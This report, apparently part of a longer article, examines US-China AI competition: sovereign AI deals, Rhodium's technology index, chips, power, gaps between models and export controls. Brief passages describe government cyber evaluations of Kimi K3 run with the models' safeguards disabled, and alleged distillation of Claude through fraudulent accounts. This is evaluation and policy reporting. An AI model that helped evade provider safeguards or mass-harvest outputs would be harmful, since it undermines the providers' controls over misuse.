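Singapore's government funds Sea-Lion, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, which it promotes as a way to keep authority over language in the region. In November 2025 the team released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen instead of an American model. Singapore can keep and change that version indefinitely, but it depends on Alibaba to release newer Qwen models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep publishing their models. If they stopped, countries would keep the models they had downloaded, but those would fall behind the most advanced ones.

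### Sovereignty as a product

Critics also object that foreign companies sell much of what is called "sovereign AI". Nvidia markets "AI factories" to governments, and its 2024 investor presentation included a world map of the sovereign AI projects it was involved in. The French defence company Thales signed a deal with Google in May for a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and Telefónica signed a similar one in Spain, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

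Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the concessions that British and American oil companies obtained in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Governments remained formally sovereign and kept title to the land, while foreign companies held exclusive rights over the oilfields. The researchers worry that technology companies will define sovereignty to suit their products. A "sovereign cloud", for example, can satisfy one long-standing meaning of the word by keeping data inside a country's borders, but fail to satisfy another by letting outsiders decide what happens there.

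Yew and colleagues concede that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies offer to bring one in, and any country with electricity and money can host a data centre. But buyers of AI are worse off than the oil states were in one respect. Middle Eastern governments that nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s still had the oil. A government that seized a data centre would have chips that lose their value within a few years, and no one would sell it new ones.

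Buying a foreign product can still make a country more independent, depending on the terms. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much technology and skill the supplier transfers to the buyer. A buyer can also ask what would still work a year after the supplier left. A country with local engineers, its own chips and downloaded models would keep most of its services running, while one that rented a foreign model under a national brand name would lose the service as soon as the supplier left.

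Supporters of American leadership, Beijing, critics of the AI race and countries that want to depend on neither power disagree about facts as well as values. They disagree about which country is ahead, and in which layers of the AI stack. This matters to a middle power because it can play two suppliers against each other only if both are good enough. They also disagree about whether export controls hold China back or mostly push it, and everyone else, to find substitutes, and about whether a lead in AI turns into military or economic power. If it doesn't, a country that rents last year's model loses little. Finally, they disagree about whether the contest weakens human rights in China, in the United States and in the countries that buy from them.

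## Which country is ahead, and in what

American companies build the most capable AI models and own most of the world's AI computing power. China is the largest refiner of nearly every important mineral, has more electricity to spare, and makes most of the world's phones and drones. Both depend on Taiwan for most of the advanced chips they buy or would like to buy. People who say one country is winning are often thinking of a single layer of the AI stack.

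### Eight layers on one scale

In August 2026 Rhodium Group scored eight layers of technology from 0 (dependent on others) to 4 (dominant). The scores are based on each side's share of world production, usually counted by where the factories are, and in practice equal that share multiplied by four. The American side makes 98% of ion implanters, a type of chipmaking machine, and scores 3.9 for them. It makes 51% of older types of chip and scores 2.0.

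Each group's score is the average of these scores, and each layer's score is the average of its groups. In semiconductors, the American side scored 3.5 for equipment, 3.7 for materials, 2.0 for older chips, 3.6 for the most advanced chips and 3.1 for memory, for an average of 3.2.

The "American side" in the index is a bloc that Rhodium calls the G7+, which includes the G7 countries, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

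| Layer | United States | Its partners | Whole bloc | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

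The United States and its partners together lead China in four layers, trail in three and tie in one. The United States alone is well ahead only in cloud infrastructure and applications. Its lead therefore depends heavily on its partners, and Rhodium acknowledges that they don't all have the same policy toward China. They also have their own reasons to want independence from Washington, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed.

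The index understates American influence over chips because chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes count towards Taiwan's score. Averaging also hides chokepoints. China's strength in older chips raises its semiconductor score, but it doesn't help a company that needs a lithography machine, and the bloc makes all the lithography machines Rhodium counted.

### Minerals and electricity

China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the International Energy Agency tracks. Other countries have ore, but much of it goes to China for processing. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop on average, according to an agency estimate cited by Rhodium, so this advantage should last into the 2030s.

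The germanium market is tiny, but it can affect AI because the metal goes into the glass core of fibre-optic cable, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium and restricted exports in 2023. In October 2025 it announced a broader rule, under which magnets made anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence if they contained as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths. Beijing postponed that rule for a year as part of a trade truce, and Rhodium Group doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

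China appears to have a large lead in electricity. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than twice the US figure. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Much of the power would come from coal plants that now run less than half the time.

But China can't freely buy American hardware, and its own uses more power. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, built from its Ascend 910C chips, needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system to do the same amount of computing. The calculation is then:

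280 GW ÷ 2.5 = 112 GW

Rhodium estimates that China's 280 gigawatts of electricity would support as much computing as about 110 gigawatts would with Nvidia chips, because Huawei's chips use 2.5 times as much power for the same work. The American figure must be below 140 gigawatts, since China's is more than twice as large, so the two countries would have the electricity for broadly similar amounts of computing. The ratio of 2.5 comes from a comparison made in April 2025, and Rhodium assumed that it would hold until 2030. If Nvidia improved faster than Huawei and the ratio rose to 4, China's electricity would support the equivalent of only 70 gigawatts.

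Shayne Heffernan, a financial commentator, believes that energy will decide the contest. He writes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Yet he calculates that by the end of 2026, all the chips Huawei has produced since 2025 will fill at most about 10% of China's data centres. On those numbers, China will run short of chips long before it runs short of power, as Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI concludes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but it doesn't produce more of them. It could decide the contest only if American companies had so little power that their better chips sat idle.

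### Chips and memory

Chipmakers label each generation of their technology with a size in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes Huawei's AI processors with a 7-nanometre process. TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times what SMIC and Huawei have at 7 nanometres, and TSMC is moving most of its production to 2 nanometres and below.

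Rhodium Group projects that China could make the processors for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. The range is wide because it depends on two unknowns. One is how much of its 7-nanometre capacity China gives to AI chips instead of phones. The other is the yield, the share of chips that work when they come off the line. The high projection assumes a 50% yield, and the low one implies about 20%. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put SMIC's actual yield at 26% in September 2026, against 90% at TSMC, according to Heffernan. Scaling Rhodium's projections to that yield gives the two middle rows here:

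| Capacity given to AI chips | Yield | Ascend chips in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 20% | 1.2 million |
| 25% | 26% | about 1.6 million |
| 50% | 26% | about 3.1 million |
| 50% | 50% | just over 6 million |

Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year ending in the third quarter of 2025. Even in the best case, China would not match that number until 2027.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300, one of the Blackwell family, has about seven times the raw arithmetic performance of Huawei's Ascend 950. If all the chips were one of those two models, 6 million Ascends would match about 860,000 Blackwells, and 1.2 million would match about 170,000. These figures are rough because the performance of real systems also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

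Memory may hold China back more than processors do. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed it data fast enough. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make about 85% of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes the rest. The United States bans the sale of this memory to China, so Huawei is using up a limited stockpile. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a recent type in small quantities but has not yet shown it can do so at scale.

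China does much better with ordinary chips. CXMT's share of world capacity for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024. China also made 40% of the world's older-generation chips in 2025, up from about 17% in 2015. Such chips control motors and sensors, and one humanoid robot might need about 1,000 of them.

### Where the computing power is

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The American share has risen from 60% to 63% in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. Epoch AI's researchers could track the chips through customs records because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips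 in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

China received about 18% of the chips over the same period but 10% or less of the computing power, so the average chip that went to China was at most slightly more than half as powerful as the world average. These figures count chips by the country they go to, so computing power that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian.

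According to Rhodium, American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would spend $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese companies $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5. The two sets of figures cover different companies and kinds of spending, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that China is catching up.

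DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's models lagged mainly because of limited computing power. He said the largest American models already used 800 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time, while Chinese developers were still using tens of billions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released two months later, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only an estimated 50 to 100 billion at a time.

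Liang also said the shortage makes it harder for China to keep researchers, who want to run experiments. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to a study Qian cites. She estimates that pay at Chinese laboratories is about an eighth of the American level. She doubts that China has an advantage in data, because developers in both countries train on largely the same internet and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Qian is arguing against people who cite China's strengths as a reason not to regulate AI, but her figures on researchers don't depend on that argument.

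### Devices, networks and applications

China's lead in devices matters more as AI moves out of data centres and into machines. In Rhodium's index, China scores 3.8 for drones, close to complete dominance, and 2.6 for smartphones. The bloc still leads in industrial robots, by 2.5 to 1.3, mainly because of Japanese and European makers. But in 2024 Chinese suppliers won most of their home market for the first time. Morgan Stanley estimated that building Tesla's second-generation Optimus humanoid robot without Chinese parts would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000.

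The US and China are shutting each other's companies out of their mobile networks. In the rest of the world, the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE have sold about half of all 5G radio equipment since 2018. American companies dominate business software and have the most popular AI application, ChatGPT, whose app had almost 995 million monthly users in June 2026. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 324 million.

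### How far behind Chinese models are

Rhodium rated the two countries as tied in models by combining test results, where the United States leads, with downloads of open-weight models, where China leads. The tie does not mean that Chinese models are as good as American ones. By Rhodium's count, Chinese models had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025 and American ones 31%. Download counts leave out closed models like ChatGPT, and they vary widely. MIT and Hugging Face put the Chinese share at 17% for an overlapping period.

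In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It was the most detailed official test of a Chinese model, and CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind.

The method comes from school examinations. Some students are abler than others and some questions are harder than others, and a statistician can estimate both from a table of who got what right. CAISI treated models as students and assumed that the chance *p* of a model solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability *θ* and the task's difficulty *δ*:

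*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

It then converted ability into a points scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

CAISI converted the score into a gap in months by finding the American model that had performed at V4's level. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

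DeepSeek reported that V4 matched American models that were only two months old. Its results differ from CAISI's mostly because the two used different tests. V4 scored 96% on a mathematics competition where GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. No developer could have trained a model on PortBench's tasks, and CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. But outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls.

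V4 is also cheap to run. CAISI found that it cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven tests.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 led to a sharper disagreement in July. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, declared that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

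American and British government testers then examined K3's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When asked to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target. The best American models did so about 20 times.

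This is strong evidence of a gap in hacking, but it doesn't show how good K3 is at other tasks. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which would have made the public versions refuse some of this work. They also estimated K3's overall hacking score from those 41 browser tasks alone, which left a wide margin of error. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* judged the model more broadly and put it at least four months behind, with six as the best guess.

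### Why the estimates differ

Even when people agree on test scores, they can measure the time gap between US and Chinese models in several ways. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* applies these methods to K3. On the Artificial Analysis ranking, the nearest stronger model was Fable 5, launched 37 days before K3, and the nearest weaker one was Opus 4.8, launched 49 days before. By either date, the gap looks like a matter of weeks, but this result depends on when companies happen to release their models. Fitting a trend line through each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines removes much of the effect of release timing.

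Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one index. It finds that every model to set a record on the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Its newer comparison of open-weight and closed models, which covers the period since January 2026, shows an average gap of four months, or 8 index points. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a fair guide to the recent gap between the two countries.

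Four months may sound like a big improvement on seven, but the pace of progress also changed. According to Epoch AI's trend figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace 8 points would take about seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

If the leaders gained those 8 points in about four months, they were improving faster than usual, so the follower was fewer months behind but not much closer in ability.

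The gap also varies by skill. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the institute made the measurements. On Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

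Giving the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage is more misleading than giving it in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's yearly AI Index. That number comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The percentage difference between these scores means little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. A 39-point gap means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

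In October, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the US lead over China in AI at 3%, a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). They measured it with LiveBench, a set of puzzles and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The state newspaper China Daily reported the figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

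Seven weeks later, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47, which is 28% lower, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In the meantime, Anthropic had released a stronger model, and Artificial Analysis had added new tests on which Chinese models did worse.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one fixed set of tests over many years, because tests become outdated. Once the best models score close to full marks, they can't pull further ahead, and a follower seems to catch up until a new, harder test shows the gap again. The larger gaps on harder tests are therefore probably a better guide to the most difficult work, and the smaller gaps on older tests to everyday use.

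### Unreleased models

All these comparisons date a model from its release, but American companies use their best models privately before releasing them. Anthropic's selected partners had Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before the company released Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. If Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are about equally capable, K3 was more than three months behind Anthropic, rather than 37 days, when it came out in July.

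Public comparisons may therefore understate the American lead. Chinese companies may also be holding back models, and outsiders cannot measure the difference. An unreleased model can help its owner write code and design the next model, but a business in India or Germany can choose only among models that are on sale or free to download.

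## Whether export controls hold China back

The United States has its widest lead over China in computing power, and Washington has restricted China's access to it since 2022. It is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the restrictions, because American companies also have far more money to spend on data centres, and in 2026 Beijing held up hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. The rules have also changed almost every year, and Chinese companies have found a legal way round most versions of them.

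### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. For AI chips it relies mainly on a number called total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

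990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more on a measure of computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip of the time but exchanged data more slowly, so Nvidia could legally sell it to China. DeepSeek trained R1 on it.

A year later BIS dropped the test of data exchange and began to measure performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explained. Without the density test, a company could sell several small chips that together do the work of a banned one. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368 and a low density but kept the very fast memory that makes it good at running finished models, a job the thresholds did not measure.

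BIS also restricts the machines that Chinese factories would need to make such chips themselves. In 2023 it added equipment for making certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch rules. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which explains why Huawei now relies on a stockpile.

Most of these goods come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can still need an American licence if their makers used American technology, software or machines, as practically every advanced chip factory does. The licence requirement also depends on who owns the buyer, so the Singapore branch of a Chinese company needs permission for restricted chips just as its head office does, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules (Mondaq's *BIS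 Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)).

### From the H20 ban to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in practice banned the sales, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars' worth of inventory. The administration reversed its decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, but by then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

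In December 2025, a few weeks after meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times that of the chip he had banned eight months earlier.

BIS set the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test each shipment, and Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers. The government's share rose to 25%, which it collects as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the tariff applies when they enter the United States on their way to China.

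Under the policy, an approved Chinese company could apply to put H200s in a data centre in Shanghai, but BIS kept its presumption of refusal for applications to send them to the same company's data centre in Singapore.

For Nvidia's H200 chip, at least, Beijing became a bigger obstacle to Chinese purchases than Washington. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each. Beijing withheld approval for bigger imports, and by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200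 Chips to China* (2026) reported that, according to Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, China had already largely refused to take delivery.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could be choosy about the H200 partly because they could rent better chips in other countries. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether that covered a Malaysian data centre renting out computing time to ByteDance, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out. BIS had also long advised that providing computing capacity was a service and fell outside its export rules.

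Data centres then spread quickly across South-East Asia. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024. He attributed much of the growth to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than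 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In terms of the H200, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Chinese developer can rent about 330 chips abroad without the provider needing a licence, according to VOA. That figure fits newer Nvidia models with more than twice the power of an H200. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, each rated about the same as an H200, so the limit allows little more than a third of that cluster's computing power.

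In principle, the company could rent several smaller blocks in data centres that have no link to one another. These would be of little use for training, which needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, but they would work well enough for answering users' questions. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may train their models at home and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

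The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. Companies such as ByteDance have an obvious use for chips both to rank videos and to train language models, so inspectors will have to make sure that chips rented for the first purpose are not used for the second.

The rule also requires a licence for four South-East Asian countries and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use the chips. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report to BIS every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also threatens import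 restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

BIS now maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but the legal basis for this is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control renting. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not.

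### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Four days before BIS issued the rule, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. American intelligence officials also reportedly suspect Alice Huang of working with Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Jensen Huang has said he does not believe she was a spy.

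The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce had not added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that Americans generally need a licence to supply, although Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and several others had argued for months that it belonged there.

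In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the scandal prompted the rule. If so, we can infer little from its timing about whether officials had found the older controls to be failing.

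Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November under pressure from Trump. Ten days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang blamed a supply chain in which Nvidia's customers resell to other customers, who resell again, and said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

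### What would count as success

American officials have given the controls several aims. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS wrote that the October 2022 rules restricted exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. The December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. When BIS loosened the H200 policy, it wrote about keeping America's technological superiority.

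The controls could meet one of these aims and miss another. Facial recognition runs well on unrestricted chips, so the controls might delay China's best language models by half a year but have almost no effect on police cameras. They might also slow Chinese AI in 2027 while giving Huawei the customers it needs to catch up by 2035. Most of the available evidence concerns computing power and models, so it is mainly relevant to the aim of delaying advanced AI.

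### Signs that the controls work

Chinese executives keep complaining about a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder blamed it for his models' lag, and Tencent's president said the November rule set everyone in China back. Executives may prefer to blame Washington when explaining delays to investors, but their complaints embarrass a government that promotes self-reliance. Even the state-run Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, as saying that the gap between the two countries' top models "could persist for quite some time". Xiang named advanced lithography machines, which China cannot buy, as a remaining bottleneck in chipmaking.

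Miller wrote in *The chip war's next battleground* that Chinese AI shares slumped within weeks of the November rule. Companies have since delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to SemiAnalysis. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's Colette Kress expected no loss in total revenue, because other buyers were already queuing for its newest chips. If she is right, chips that would have served Chinese companies will go to their competitors, widening the gap between them.

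The widening gap in data-centre spending is weaker evidence. A company can't spend money on chips it can't buy, so the controls probably explain some of the gap. But Chinese companies also have less capital, and the American building boom that followed ChatGPT would have happened without them.

### How chips and abilities get through

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. A Blackwell chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts once cooling and supporting equipment are included, so if they were all Blackwells:

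1,500,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 750,000 chips

In raw arithmetic performance, the smuggled chips would nearly match the most optimistic projection of Huawei's total 2027 output, equivalent to about 860,000 Blackwells. Some of the chips are presumably older and weaker, and the figure is one firm's estimate of a hidden trade. Even at half that size, smuggling would still be among China's main sources of computing power.

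Researchers found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The patterns support earlier American accusations about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. However, they do not show whether the developers used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad, since a model trained on Blackwells in Malaysia should have the same patterns as one trained on Blackwells in China.

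Distillation gets round the controls without any hardware crossing a border. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Beijing rejects such accusations. Anthropic competes with these companies, and only it has the account records, so outsiders can't easily check its claim.

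If the accusation is true, the gap between models is a less reliable measure of how well the controls work. A developer that copies some of a stronger model's abilities needs fewer experiments and so fewer chips. The controls could therefore have severely cut China's computing power even though its models trail by only a few months, but they would still have failed, at least in part, to delay advanced AI.

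### A push towards open models and Chinese chips

Controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, around major American policy announcements. It counted forks, the copies programmers make of a project in order to change it. Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around announcements that directly restricted computing power.

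An extra 0.143 forks a week is about one every seven weeks, a small effect on the average project, though it adds up over thousands of projects. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models to run on weaker machines.

Jin and colleagues present this as an association. Chinese policy had favoured open source before the controls, and the October 2022 rules came only weeks before ChatGPT set off a worldwide boom in language models. Companies such as Alibaba also have commercial reasons to give models away, because they sell the cloud services that run them. But a company that fears losing access to foreign technology has a reason to work on software that nobody can withdraw. If the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open source, they helped to produce the free models that now compete with American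 ones in India and elsewhere.

Beijing's refusal to accept Nvidia's H200 chips has weakened the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on the company. Political analyst Ian Bremmer says in GZERO Media that China depends on the chips anyway, which is why people smuggle them. But the controls guarantee customers for Huawei, and Chinese analysts told Global Times that the end of H200 shipments could speed the move to domestic chips for running existing models.

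Huawei's ability to supply those customers depends largely on chipmaking machines, which the United States needs its allies' help to restrict. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt America's restrictions on selling and servicing the machines. Senators were still considering a proposal to align allies' controls in mid-November, and it had not become law by early December. Two other bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls on chip exports and also have support from both parties. Bremmer expects Congress to attach some new controls to the annual defence bill.

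### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how China would have done if Washington had never restricted its access to chips. China's drive for self-reliance started years before the controls, and Chinese chatbots have developed almost entirely under them. Any estimate of the controls' effect therefore depends on assumptions, and the best anyone can do is make those explicit.

Since 2022 China has received about 18% of the world's AI chips but at most 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker than average. Suppose that without controls it had bought the same number of chips, and that they had been of average power. It would then have about 18% of the computing power, or 1.8 times what it has. Suppose also that the computing power available to developers doubles every seven months. The controls would then have cost China:

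log₂(1.8) × 7 ≈ 5.9 months

This figure is close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI finds between Chinese and American models, but the match is partly luck. The figure measures a delay in computing power, and models also depend on researchers, data and methods. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad or smuggled in, so the real effect may be smaller. The effect could also be larger, because without the controls Chinese companies would probably have bought more chips as well as better ones. If Beijing would have steered companies to Huawei anyway, the controls account for less of the delay.

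The November rule should be a better test because it closes off a large source of chips on a known date. If the controls matter as much as their supporters think, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If the gap stays the same, smuggling, distillation or better methods can make up for most of what China loses.

### China's own controls

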